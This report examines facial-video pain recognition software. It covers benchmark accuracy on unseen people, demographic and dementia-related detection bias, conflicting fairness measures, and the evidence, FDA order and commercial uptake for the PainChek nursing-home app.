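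To test whether features learned from heat pain would help recognise electrical pain, Prajod and colleagues trained networks on faces of people exposed to heat and applied them to AI4Pain, where electrodes on the arm and hand caused the pain. Their 49.00% on the official test is 7 points below the current best, so some of what the networks learned from heat seems to carry over, but they were still wrong about half the time. The dual-stream model also reused heat features, because its video part was first trained on BioVid clips, but its AI4Pain score comes from the validation set.

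### People against software

Low scores would matter less if people did no better on the same clips. *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021) compares models with human observers on seven-second clips of 127 healthy adults from X-ITE. In each clip, the person received no stimulus, or heat or electricity at one of three strengths, which makes seven classes. Two observers with some training in recognising facial expressions of pain classified about a tenth of the clips. The researchers tested their models on those clips after training them on clips of other people.

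| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 14.2% |
| Simple baseline model | 19.8% |
| Two human observers | 21.1% |
| Best model | 27.8% |

The best model's lead over the observers was statistically significant, but the comparison was uneven. The model was trained on thousands of labelled clips from the same experiment. The observers had to tell heat from electricity by the strength of the reaction, with a "severe" reaction meaning strong heat and a "more severe" one meaning strong electricity, which is a distinction nurses don't need to make. The observers were also not caregivers, although Othman and colleagues cite evidence that experience does not necessarily improve people's judgement of others' pain.

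Both results are poor, mainly because many volunteers' faces did not react. To compensate, Othman and colleagues gave clips with a visible reaction more weight in training, but the best model improved only from 27.1% to 27.8%. With three classes (no stimulus and two strengths of either heat or electricity), the model averaged 51.7%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Othman and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical trials against established pain assessment. They also cite a study by Sikka and colleagues in which software and nurses estimated children's own ratings of their pain after surgery. The software did as well as the nurses for ongoing pain, and better for pain during an examination. This comparison is more useful than the one on X-ITE because the observers were nurses, the patients had real pain and the pain labels did not come from facial expressions.

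### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use only people who are not in the training data, and the developers would choose every setting before seeing the test results. It would include mild and moderate pain, as well as people who are frightened, laughing, talking or exerting themselves. Pain would be as common in the test as it is where the system will be used. Wherever possible, the label would be the person's own rating, given close to the time of filming. Some recordings would come from a different place and camera than the training recordings, and clips in which the software could not find the face would count as failures.

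A report of such a test would give sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that were correct, at a threshold fixed beforehand. It would give a confidence interval based on the number of people, because 1,000 frames of one face provide little evidence of how well the system will work on another patient. It would also give nurses' results on the same clips.

None of the results in this section meets all these conditions. The closest figures for software that uses only video of the face are these:

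| Test on unseen people | Best accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BioVid, no heat or the strongest heat | 86.65% | 50% |
| BioVid, all five levels | 40.40% | 20% |
| AI4Pain official test, three classes | 56.00% | at least 33% |
| X-ITE, seven classes | 27.8% | 14% |
| BioVid, two extremes, after training on shoulder patients and emotions | 57.6% | 50% |

All five tests used healthy volunteers and labels that give the strength of the stimulus, not what the person felt. The two highest BioVid figures, taken from the list in the multimodal paper, are for a single model that scores well above most others.

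The pain labels for Bi and colleagues' clinic videos were closer to fair, since patients with chronic pain rated themselves straight after filming. But on these videos, the best model did only slightly better than always choosing the most common pain band.

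## Which groups the systems read less well

Software that is accurate on average can still work badly for some groups. It may fail to find their faces, or find them but score them less accurately. Its developers may also have trained it on ratings from observers who underrated a group's pain. This bias is the hardest problem to notice, because the software's scores look correct when researchers check them against ratings from the same observers.

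Real recordings of pain show too few people to compare groups well. The University of Regina recordings of older adults, for example, include scored videos of 74 women but only 21 men. Taati and colleagues therefore used a commercial image generator to make portraits of 5,355 fictional people. Each person has a neutral portrait and a second one that shows either pain or something else, such as talking or laughing. The resulting dataset, SynPain, contains 10,710 images, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, of young adults (20 to 35) and old ones (75 to 93), and of people from five ethnic groups. The whole set cost less than $800.

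An image is labelled "pain" if the generator was told to produce a face in pain. Two people sorted the images by expression, and their choices matched these labels 96% and 94% of the time.

### When the software finds no face

Taati and colleagues ran the SynPain images through version 9.1 of FaceReader, the commercial program that codes action units. The table gives the percentage of images in which it found no face, and so returned no action units:

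| Group | Pain | Other expression | Neutral | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29.9 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| South Asian | 17.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| White | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| East Asian | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

FaceReader also failed more often on old faces (6.8%) than on young ones (1.2%), and more often on men (6.6%) than on women (2.0%). The failure rate was 18.8% for Black men and 4.8% for Black women. The images were readable, since another program, Py-Feat, detected the faces with an average confidence above 0.99.

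FaceReader failed to give a reading most often when the face showed pain, which is when a reading matters most. Suppose a system recognises pain in 80% of the pained faces it finds. With FaceReader's failure rates, it would recognise pain in 77% of all pained White faces and 56% of all pained Black faces. If the developers left out the images without a reading, they would report 80% for both groups. Video gives the software more chances than a single picture, but this helps little if it keeps failing on the same person.

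Real recordings show a similar problem. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) tested NISL2020, a program that detects action units, on seven collections of coded faces in *Female, white, 27?*. Its face detector found 48.8% of the African-American faces and 95.1% of the others. Most of the missed faces came from a collection with soft lighting and a dark-blue background, where it found only 20.0% of the African-American women's faces and 6.8% of the African-American men's, but more than 98% of the faces in every other group. In a brighter collection it found 85.8% of African-American and 93.8% of Euro-American faces. Increasing the pictures' contrast did not recover enough of the missed faces. Dim light in a bedroom at night could cause the same problem.

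When Pahl and colleagues scored the program only on the faces it had found, its F1 score was 0.54 for African-American people and 0.57 for Euro-American people. When they counted every missed face as an error, the scores fell to 0.18 and 0.52. The usual practice of dropping frames in which the program finds no face would have hidden almost all of this difference.

### Landmarks on the faces of people with dementia

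After finding a face, the software has to place landmarks on it. Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, reported that dementia affects how well programs do this on faces seen from the front. The same group then tested seven landmark programs (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019, *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*). They used eight frontal pictures of each of 86 people from the Regina recordings, 44 of them cognitively healthy and 42 living in long-term care with dementia. They marked 68 points on each face by hand and counted a program's result as a success if its typical error was within 5% of the face's diagonal.

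All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia. On average they succeeded with 80% of the pictures of healthy people and 64% of the pictures of people with dementia. The Face Alignment Network, which Rezaei and colleagues used to prepare faces for their pain model, succeeded with 82% and 62% in its two-dimensional version. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose, where most pain-related movements happen, than around the jaw and brows. The four programs tested on faces in profile did worse on both groups, succeeding with 35% to 45% of the pictures of healthy people and 22% to 37% of the pictures of people with dementia.

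Dementia itself may not be the cause, since age, frailty or missing teeth could also make facial landmarks harder to place. In the scored Regina videos, the people with dementia were on average seven years older than the healthy group, and they lived in institutions.

### Scores for the faces that the software finds

Taati and colleagues also used SynPain to test the model from Rezaei and colleagues, which compares each face with a neutral picture of the same person. They used the released version, which had learned from the shoulder patients and the Regina recordings:

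| Faces | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.696 |
| Women | 0.749 |
| Men | 0.670 |
| Young | 0.729 |
| Old | 0.663 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.721 |
| East Asian | 0.708 |
| Black | 0.697 |
| White | 0.690 |
| South Asian | 0.667 |

The differences add up for some people, with an AUROC of 0.795 for young women, 0.647 for old men and 0.623 for old East Asian faces. The model therefore works less well on old faces, although it was built for older adults. Rezaei and colleagues had found only a small difference between the sexes on real faces, with correlations of 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women.

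Black and White faces had almost the same AUROC, which does not contradict the FaceReader results, because the two programs differ. But an equal AUROC does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a model gives two White patients in pain scores of 6 and 5, and two without pain 3 and 2. It gives two Black patients in pain 4 and 3, and two without pain 1 and 0. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in each group, but with a threshold of 4.5 the system flags both White patients in pain and neither of the Black ones. The F1 score, which does depend on a threshold, was also similar for Black (0.712) and White faces (0.703), but a program that flagged every image would have scored about 0.70 and 0.68.

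### What synthetic faces can and cannot show

If a face detector misses a synthetic face, that is good evidence of a fault, because anyone can see that the picture contains a face. Synthetic faces also let researchers compare thousands of faces from groups that real collections barely cover, and share the images without exposing any patient.

The SynPain pictures are weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody in them felt pain and the researchers did not match the expressions across groups. If the generator draws men's pain less clearly than women's, the model will score worse on men even if it reads both equally well. One of Taati and colleagues' experiments suggests this. They trained new versions of the model on SynPain alone. The version trained only on men's faces scored 0.574 on men, while the version trained only on women's faces scored 0.750 on women. If the model just needed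 more examples of men, the first version should have done better. The results for age were similar, with a version trained only on young faces scoring 0.695 on young faces and a version trained only on old faces scoring 0.643 on old faces.

The pictures are also easier to read than patients on a ward. Nearly all the faces look straight at the camera, and the researchers told the generator to leave out glasses, hats and hands. Even the neutral faces had an average PSPI of 2.9 when it was calculated from FaceReader's action units, compared with 4.3 for other expressions and 6.7 for pain. The variety of faces is also uneven. The researchers named 43 nationalities when they asked for White faces but only nine for East Asian ones, and a face-recognition program rated 5.7% of the pairs of East Asian women as very similar. SynPain can therefore show where a system may fail, but it cannot give the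 error rate for real patients.

Raina, Monares and colleagues, in *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces*, avoided the problem of unmatched expressions by using software that sets each facial movement exactly. They gave the same face light or dark skin and ran the pictures through the first stage of a pain model trained on the shoulder patients. Any difference in the results between the two versions had to come from skin colour.

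Darker skin lowered the model's estimate of tightened eyelids (AU7) and raised its estimate of a raised upper lip (AU10), on both an African and a European face shape. Nine of 18 comparisons showed a difference that met the researchers' strict standard for significance, but neither skin colour consistently received higher estimates. Both movements count towards PSPI, so the errors may partly cancel out. The evidence is thin because the 224 pictures amount to 56 for each combination of face shape and skin colour, exactly enough to show one man's face at every setting. The researchers also had to help the face detector, because it missed or misplaced some dark-skinned faces after finding the light-skinned versions correctly.

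### Age, glasses and the faces in the training data

Pahl and colleagues used real faces in their tests, which complement the tests on synthetic faces. Four people estimated the age and ethnicity of the people in the collections where the original researchers had not published them. The average age was 27, and 71% of the frames showed someone between 20 and 30. The shoulder patients were clearly older than the people in the other collections, and most were over 35.

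NISL2020 and OpenFace both scored lower on older people. NISL2020's F1 score was 0.60 for people aged 25 to 34, 0.30 for those aged 45 to 54, and 0.22 for the only person over 74. OpenFace's score fell from 0.38 at ages 25 to 34 to 0.06 for the one person between 65 and 74. Both tests included only a few older people, and many of those in NISL2020's test came from the shoulder archive, whose video is of poor quality. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the video rather than the faces.

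Glasses also caused errors. NISL2020's F1 score for lowered brows was 0.31 for people without glasses and 0.09 for the 18 people who wore them. Many nursing-home residents wear glasses, so a system for nursing homes needs to be tested on people who wear them.

OpenFace did better on men (0.40) than on women (0.35), while NISL2020 did better on women (0.61) than on men (0.55). OpenFace also scored higher on African-American faces (0.45) than on Euro-American ones (0.37), even though Euro-Americans dominate the collections researchers usually train on. Developers therefore cannot use the training data alone to predict which groups a program will read badly, and have to test the program on each group.

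### Men and women among the shoulder patients

Green and colleagues compared four models on the shoulder archive: a convolutional network, a vision transformer, and two support vector machines, an older method that separates classes by finding a boundary between them. They counted every frame with a PSPI above 0 as pain. Their tables give the number of correct and incorrect results for each sex. For example, the convolutional network missed 80 of the 553 pain frames of men (14.5%) and 73 of the 1,131 pain frames of women (6.5%). The same calculation for all four models gives:

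| Model | Pain missed, men | Pain missed, women | False alarms, men | False alarms, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 14.5% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 5.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 17.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 18.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

All four models missed men's pain about twice as often as women's, and raised false alarms on a larger share of women's pain-free frames. They seem to have a lower threshold for reporting pain in women. One possible reason is that pain was twice as common in the women's frames (23% against 11% in the test set), so a model that can tell the sexes apart could learn to predict it more often for women. Women's stronger facial expressions could also contribute.

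An attempt to balance the training data may have made this worse. Pain frames were scarce, so the researchers generated more by blending existing frames of the same person. Because more of the original pain frames showed women, the training set went from nearly equal numbers of each sex to 20,630 frames of men and 27,384 of women.

The differences come from only 12 men and 13 women, so one person could have a large effect on them. Suppose that one man supplied 100 of the men's 553 pain frames and that the network missed 60 of them. It would then have missed only 20 of the other men's 453 pain frames, or 4.4%, which is lower than the women's rate. Green and colleagues did not publish results for each person, so readers cannot rule this out. The four models agree, but they all used the same 25 people, so their agreement is weak evidence about anyone else.

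Every patient appeared in both the training and the test frames, so the gap between the sexes could be larger or smaller for patients the system wasn't trained on. The pain labels are PSPI scores, which are calculated from facial movements, so "missed pain" here means missed facial movement.

### Why fairness measures disagree

Green and colleagues calculated seven measures of fairness, and no model scored best on all of them. The convolutional network was more accurate for men (96.9%) than for women (95.9%), even though the share of pain it missed was more than twice as high for men. Most of the men's frames showed no pain, and the network classified those very accurately, which raised its overall accuracy for men.

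Of the four models, the non-linear support vector machine had the smallest difference in accuracy between men and women, at 0.3 points. But it also had the largest gap in missed pain, at 18.6% for men and 9.5% for women, so choosing a model by the accuracy difference alone would select the one that is least fair to men in pain.

Another measure, demographic parity, requires the system to flag men and women equally often. A related one, disparate impact, is the men's rate divided by the women's, so 1 is the ideal. But pain was less common in the men's frames in this test set, so a model that made no mistakes would flag 11.5% of the men's frames and 23.2% of the women's, giving a disparate impact of 0.50. The four models scored between 0.46 and 0.51. The linear support vector machine scored closest to the ideal, partly because it wrongly flagged 130 men's frames, more than any other model.

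A third kind of measure asks whether a flag means the same for both sexes, which depends on the share of flags that are correct:

correct share = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that, for both sexes, a model flags 90% of the frames that show pain and 3% of those that don't. With pain in 11.5% of men's frames and 23.2% of women's, 80% of its flags for men would be correct and 90% of its flags for women. To make those shares equal, the developer would have to accept different error rates for men and women. When pain is more common in one group, an imperfect system generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal shares of correct flags.

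The right measure for comparing groups depends on how the system's result is used. If a missed case leaves a patient without pain relief, the share of pain that the system misses should be similar in every group. If patients flagged as being in pain are given opioids, the share of flags that are correct matters as well. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either share.

### How observers' bias gets into the labels

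Many labels come from people who watched a patient and judged how much pain the patient was in. Those judgements can depend on who the patient is, but this report has so far treated the labels as correct.

Zhang, Losin and colleagues tested this in *Gender Biases in Estimation of Others' Pain* (2021), using videos from the shoulder archive. In the first experiment, 50 volunteers watched six-second clips of six men and six women and rated each patient's pain from 0 to 100. The average ratings were almost the same (34.1 for women and 33.4 for men). The researchers then adjusted for the patients' own pain ratings and the strongest PSPI score in each clip. For the same reported pain and the same expression, the volunteers rated women 2.23 points lower than men.

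A second experiment, with 197 people online and clips of all 25 patients, gave a difference of 2.67 points. Male and female observers showed the same bias. It was stronger in those who believed that women are more willing than men to report pain, which suggests that they discounted women's facial expressions. When asked whether painkillers or psychotherapy would help each patient more, the observers chose psychotherapy for 42% of the women and 38% of the men. The doses of painkiller they recommended for women and men did not differ.

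The bias is small, and a larger number of earlier studies found that observers attribute more pain to women than to men. Zhang and colleagues fairly criticise those studies for not adjusting for both expression and self-report. But their own experiments cover only a few patients, and almost none of the observers worked in healthcare.

Such ratings can feed directly into software, since Lucey and colleagues used the archive's observer ratings, which run from 0 to 5, as labels. It is unknown whether the archive's trained observers had the same bias as Zhang and colleagues' volunteers. If they did, the average difference in the two experiments, 2.45 points out of 100, would equal about 0.12 points on the archive's scale. Observers would produce about the same difference by rating one in eight of the women's clips a full point too low.

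If observers underrate women's pain, a model trained on their ratings can learn to do the same, because it can detect whether a face is a woman's. Suppose a man and a woman grimace in the same way and both rate their pain at 50 out of 100, but observers rate his at 50 and hers at 47.5. A model that returns the same ratings as the observers has no error when researchers test it against them, and a standard fairness test would not detect the bias. Only a comparison with the patients' own ratings would reveal it, and people with advanced dementia cannot give any. Their labels usually come from observational scales such as PACSLAC-II, which staff or trained evaluators fill in.

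PSPI leaves less room for this, because FACS coders grade specific movements instead of judging pain. The strength of a stimulus leaves none.

Race may also affect pain ratings. *Racialized bias in pediatric pain* (2025) cites research in which White observers recognised pain more readily on White faces than on those of other groups, and in which Black adults received fewer and weaker pain treatments than White adults. In its own experiment, 80 White parents recruited online rated the pain of computer-generated Black and White children from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 4.50 for Black children and 4.57 for White children, not a significant difference. The parents did notice pain faster on Black children's faces than on White children's, mainly when the expression was strong.

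The result makes a large bias in such ratings unlikely for these pictures. But all the faces had the same artificial expression, at two strengths, and the parents were not clinicians, so the result does not show that nurses rate real Black and White children equally. It also does not remove the concern about adults.

### What better data has achieved

The most direct remedy is to add the missing faces to the training data. Asgarian and colleagues retrained four landmark programs on pictures of the older adults and tested them on people left out of the training. The success rate of the two-dimensional Face Alignment Network rose from 82% to 96% for healthy people and from 62% to 90% for people with dementia, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 6. The gap also shrank for a second program, from 16 points to 10. It grew for the other two, and one of them became much worse for everybody. The researchers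 conclude that retraining cannot reduce the gap, but it did so for two of the four programs.

Taati and colleagues trained the pairwise model on 225,834 real images from the shoulder patients and the Regina recordings, then trained it again after adding SynPain's 2,895 synthetic faces of old people. They left out the young faces because everyone in the Regina test was old.

They measured the change with average precision, which averages the share of flagged frames that are correct as the threshold is lowered to find more pain. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores the share of frames that show pain, which is 0.125 here.

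| Measure and group | Real images only | With synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, all | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Average precision, dementia | 0.396 | 0.419 |
| Average precision, healthy | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| AUROC, all | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| AUROC, dementia | 0.787 | 0.778 |
| AUROC, healthy | 0.763 | 0.779 |

Average precision rose by a statistically significant 2.4 points overall. AUROC hardly changed, and it fell slightly for people with dementia, who need the software most. The higher average precision should mean somewhat fewer false alarms for the same amount of pain detected, but at 0.369 many flags would still be wrong.

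Some of the same researchers had earlier tried copying real expressions of pain onto synthetic faces, but this did not improve detection. Taati and colleagues think this is because the copied expressions came from the same few patients, whereas the SynPain expressions were new.

Training on more varied faces does not always help. Among models trained only on SynPain, one trained on South Asian faces alone scored 0.747 across all groups, better than the 0.720 of one trained on all five groups. More importantly, the Regina test compared people with and without dementia, but not men with women or one ethnic group with another, so it cannot show whether the synthetic faces narrowed the gaps between those groups.

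## PainChek, a pain app used in nursing homes

Most of the models described so far have run only on research recordings, but care staff already use PainChek, a smartphone app, mainly for nursing-home residents with dementia who cannot reliably say whether they are in pain. The app grew out of research at Curtin University in Western Australia. PainChek, the Sydney company that sells it, says it has been in everyday use since 2017. The pain score comes partly from the phone's camera and partly from a carer.

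### One assessment

According to PainChek's user guide, the carer first records whether the resident is at rest or has just moved. She then points the phone at the resident's face, and the app analyses three seconds of video for nine facial movements. It enters 1 for each movement it detects and 0 for each one it doesn't, and the carer cannot change these answers. She then works through 33 yes-or-no items herself. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, list all 42, of which these are examples:

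| Part | Items | Who scores it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | App | Lowered brows, tightened eyelids, parted lips |
| Voice | 9 | Carer | Groaning, crying, sighing, loud talk |
| Movement | 7 | Carer | Restlessness, freezing, guarding part of the body |
| Behaviour | 7 | Carer | Aggression, confusion, fear of touch |
| Activity | 4 | Carer | Resisting care, resting for longer, altered sleep or routine |
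| Body | 6 | Carer | Sweating, rapid breathing, painful injuries or conditions |

The app adds up the items marked 1. A total of 0 to 6 counts as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate and 16 to 42 as severe.

Six of the nine facial movements are the ones in PSPI, but the app counts them differently. It gives a slight frown the same point as a deep one, if it detects both, and it counts raised cheeks and tightened eyelids separately, so narrowed eyes can add 2 points. The other three are mouth movements, including pulled lip corners, the main movement in a smile. A broad smile that also raises the cheeks and parts the lips could add 3 points.

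PainChek's three-second clip can miss a pained expression, because such expressions come and go. In Kunz and colleagues' heat experiment, about 26 bursts of pained expression filled 142 of the 480 seconds. A three-second clip started at a random moment would have caught part of a burst about 46% of the time, or (142 + 26 × 3) / 480. Staff are more likely to catch one if they film just after moving the resident.

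Other items change too slowly to show a painkiller's effect soon after a dose. The four activity items cover the previous seven days, and painful injuries and medical conditions rarely disappear within a day. These six items alone can give a resident 6 points, the top of the "no pain" band. If staff score her again an hour after giving a painkiller, those points will probably remain, so an effective dose may look weaker than it was.

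The video analysis sometimes fails because the light is poor, the face is hidden, or the resident is moving too much or upset by the phone. Residents who thrash about in pain are among the hardest to film. When the analysis fails, the app lets the carer try again, score the face by hand or stop. In PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions* for US users, the company advises staff to use a different observational scale if further attempts fail.

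### How far the camera can move the result

The face contributes at most 9 of the 42 points, or 21%. The lower bands are narrow, however, so those points can still change the result. The table shows what happens when the camera detects none of the nine movements, and when it detects all of them:

| Points from the carer's items | No facial movements | All nine facial movements |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | No pain | Mild |
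| 3–6 | No pain | Moderate |
| 7–11 | Mild | Severe |
| 12–15 | Moderate | Severe |
| 16–33 | Severe | Severe |

The camera alone can never produce a result above "mild", and it reaches "mild" only if it detects seven of the nine facial movements. People seldom make that many at once. Narrowed eyes alone, the most common pattern among the shoulder patients, would give 2 points, and the app would report no pain unless the carer marked at least five items. The carer's items can add up to "severe" without the camera.

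A single point often determines whether the app reports pain. Babicova and colleagues studied 22 residents in one UK care home, who averaged 5.9 points at rest and 7.9 just after moving. The app counts a score of 6 as no pain and 7 as mild pain, so if the software wrongly detects one facial movement in a resident who should score 6, it reports that she is in pain.

Some of the facial items are also not clearly related to the rest of the score. In *Associations between facial expressions and observational pain in residents with dementia*, Pu, Coppieters and colleagues analysed 1,820 PainChek assessments of 46 residents with dementia and chronic pain, made before and after sessions with a social robot. Six facial movements were associated with a higher adjusted PainChek score. From strongest to weakest, they were a horizontally stretched mouth, lowered brows, parted lips, a wrinkled nose, a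 raised upper lip and closed eyes. Raised cheeks, tightened eyelids and pulled lip corners had no significant association.

The result for lip corners is not surprising, because people also pull them when they smile. The result for cheeks and eyelids is harder to explain, because narrowed eyes were the most frequent pain movement in the review of 37 studies. The app may detect these movements poorly on old faces, as FaceReader did on younger ones, or these residents may have narrowed their eyes for reasons other than pain. Pu and colleagues want human observers to validate the facial analysis before clinicians base decisions on it.

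### The US trial

To sell the app in the United States, the company tested it in four nursing homes in Iowa and one in New York. The company was the trial's lead sponsor, according to the DecenTrialz registry entry *PainChek® US Validation Nursing Home Study*.

PainChek's summary of the trial describes 104 residents with moderate to severe dementia whose caregivers judged that they could not reliably report pain. The researchers excluded anyone who was partly or wholly unable to make facial expressions, for example because of a palsy. Once a week, up to ten times per resident, one rater used PainChek while another used the Abbey Pain Scale, first with the resident at rest and then after movement. Neither rater knew the other's scores or the resident's earlier ones. The main analysis covered 103 residents.

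The agreement rate is the share of assessments in each Abbey band that PainChek put in the same band. The researchers set a target for each rate in advance:

| Abbey band | Agreement | 95% confidence interval | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
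| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

The targets were easier for moderate and severe pain, where only the estimate had to exceed 73%. The results for both would have failed the standard used for mild pain. The company warns users that the trial had few residents in severe pain and that the app's ability to assess severe pain is uncertain.

*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) also gives the trial's predictive values, the share of PainChek's results in each band that matched the Abbey result. These were 75.5% for no pain, 89% for mild, 82.8% for moderate and 38.3% for severe. The other rater saw some pain in about a quarter of the cases where PainChek reported none, and rated the pain below severe in more than six in ten of the cases where PainChek reported severe pain. Mak and colleagues attribute the low figure for severe pain to the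 small number of severe cases. It would also be low in any nursing home where severe pain is rare.

PainChek's results were also inconsistent. When raters used it to assess the same residents twice, the two results fell in the same pain band 66.7% of the time. The second result matched the first for 82% of residents first rated as having no pain, 56% of those first rated as having mild pain, 52.9% for moderate pain and 25% for severe pain. The 25% figure could come from as few as four people, and some residents' pain may have changed between assessments.

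The Abbey scale did worse on a similar test. The researchers measured how closely repeated ratings of the same person matched, using the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. PainChek scored 0.73 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.81) and the Abbey scale 0.59 (0.44 to 0.71). The app's ratings are probably more consistent, but the intervals overlap. The company expected to publish the full results in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026.

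### What agreement with the Abbey scale can show

The trial is good evidence that a nursing home could replace the Abbey scale with PainChek and get the same result for most residents, but much weaker evidence that either result correctly reflects the resident's pain.

PainChek and the Abbey scale look for many of the same things, such as groaning, guarding, sweating, confusion and old injuries. If a resident who is terrified of the hoist cries and pulls away when staff lift her, both raters may record mild pain. If another resident's hip aches but he lies still with a calm face, both may record no pain. The trial counts both cases as agreement. The developers had also calibrated PainChek's bands against the Abbey scale, which makes matching bands more likely. Comparison with the residents' own ratings would be a better test, but the trial admitted only people who could not rate their pain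 reliably. Researchers could run that test on residents with milder dementia.

The agreement rates also do not show whether the facial analysis works, because they apply to the total score, and carers supply up to 33 of its 42 points. The company could calculate agreement with and without the nine facial items to see how much the software adds.

The earlier evidence was weaker. Babicova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between PainChek and Abbey scores across 302 pairs of ratings, but the ratings came from only 22 residents of one home, all with a known painful condition or frequent treatment for pain. In a Canadian horizon scan, a short review of a new technology, Brett and Severn found that every validation study until then had fewer than 40 participants, compared the app only with the Abbey scale, and was either funded by the company or carried out by its own people. They add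 that UK guidelines recommend two other scales for people with severe cognitive impairment, whereas Babicova and colleagues cite UK guidelines in support of Abbey. The US trial was much larger, but the company also ran that one and used the same scale for comparison.

### Residents of different races

According to PainChek's trial summary, race and ethnicity did not affect the results, but the participants were less diverse than the US population. With only 103 residents, the trial could easily have missed a difference between groups. If ten of the residents were Black, each was assessed once, and the two scales agreed for seven of them, the true agreement rate for Black residents could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

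The company also cites its trial and published research to argue that the core facial expressions of pain are the same in all racial groups. Even if they are, software may not detect them equally well in every group, as FaceReader's failures on synthetic Black faces showed.

Brett and Severn report that 90% to 100% of participants in the earlier studies were white. They also describe an Australian study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total PainChek scores than other residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers used only the facial items, so the checklists are a more likely source of bias than the camera. Carers may have missed signs of pain in these residents or lacked training in how these residents express it. However, equal facial scores don't show that the camera is equally accurate for both groups unless the groups were in equal pain.

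### The FDA's order

On 6 October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to sell the app in the United States. The company had applied through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market, and the FDA's order created a new category, "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults". The FDA placed the category in class II, so these devices must meet special controls for their type as well as the general rules for devices. Australia, Canada and Singapore had already cleared the app as a class I device.

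The FDA made the app a prescription device for non-verbal patients with moderate to severe dementia who live in nursing homes. Trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, psychologists and therapists may use it. The FDA's order limits the device category to adjunctive use, so clinicians may not treat the score alone as a diagnosis. The order also defines the category as software that combines information from several "clinical pain domains", so a program that scores only the face would not clearly qualify.

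The order names two dangers. A falsely high score can lead staff to treat pain inappropriately, and a falsely low one can leave pain untreated. Either can happen because the software makes a mistake or because the user misreads the result. To control these risks, the FDA requires manufacturers to test accuracy and repeatability against a relevant clinical standard, in the patients and conditions the device is meant for. They must also document the algorithm, and show that users can operate the device correctly with only the instructions to guide them. The labelling must include:

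- the test methods and results, how the researchers selected patients, and who the patients were
- the population whose data the developers used to build or train the algorithm
- limitations, and groups for whom the device may work less well or lacks validation
- a statement that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool
- the risks of misinterpreting the output

Other companies with similar software will have to notify the FDA before selling it and meet the same controls. But the order sets no minimum accuracy and does not require evidence that patients get better pain treatment.

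The *Introduction* to PainChek's US user guide says staff should use the video analysis only on residents who are awake, and not on anyone whose face cannot move normally because of a palsy, an injury, a stroke, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis or muscular dystrophy. It also excludes people with severe depression, anxiety disorders or schizophrenia, because the illness or its treatment may change their expressions. These conditions are common in nursing homes, so staff will still need another scale for some of the people the app is meant to help.

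The FDA's order covers only people living in nursing homes, but in PainChek's *Appendix 4E ASX Preliminary Final Report* (2026), the directors tell investors that the company's permission also gives it a right to operate in US hospitals and home care. A carer's observations can supply most of the app's score, but PainChek (2026) told investors in January that the app detects pain "objectively".

### Uptake in 2026

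The company reported 90,198 licences in use at 1,990 sites at 30 June 2026, 28% more licences than a year earlier. Users had completed 21.38 million assessments, about 9.2 million of them in the previous 12 months. With an average of about 80,000 licences in use that year, that is roughly one assessment per licence every three days. The app also lets people who can speak rate their own pain, so the total does not show how often staff used the camera.

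Deployment in the United States has only begun. In April 2026, PainChek announced an agreement with Sabra, a property company that owns nursing and senior-housing facilities in the US and Canada (*Landmark North America aged care deployment with Sabra targeting 20k beds*, 2026). Sabra will pay US$55 to US$75 per bed per year for the app in homes whose operators want it, up to 20,000 beds. By June, PainChek (2026) had signed the first two contracts under the agreement, both for memory-care homes.

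The company is still small. In the year to June 2026, it received A$3.7 million from customers and lost A$8.9 million. Its directors say sales fell short of their expectations in some areas, and the auditor drew attention to a note about whether the company can continue as a going concern. A nursing home that builds its pain records around the app takes on some risk that the supplier will fail.

Some UK care homes already link PainChek to a care-record system from Person Centred Software. When PainChek detects pain, that system automatically creates a "must do" task to reassess the resident.

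### Whether residents are better off

No study had tested whether the app improves clinical outcomes when Babicova and colleagues wrote in 2021, and Brett and Severn found none in 2023. One Australian estimate put the health benefit at A$1.4 billion over ten years, but this was based on an assumption that the app would cut the years lost to disability by 5% among people with dementia in moderate pain.

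In its *PCK Quarterly update*, PainChek says that an independent evaluation of a Scottish pilot found up to 40% fewer falls, a 25% decrease in painkiller use and a 33% decrease in antipsychotic prescriptions. The Care Inspectorate, which regulates care services in Scotland, ran the pilot. Staff at 21 services completed 9,693 assessments, 22.7% of which showed pain. None of the services had any documented pain assessments beforehand.

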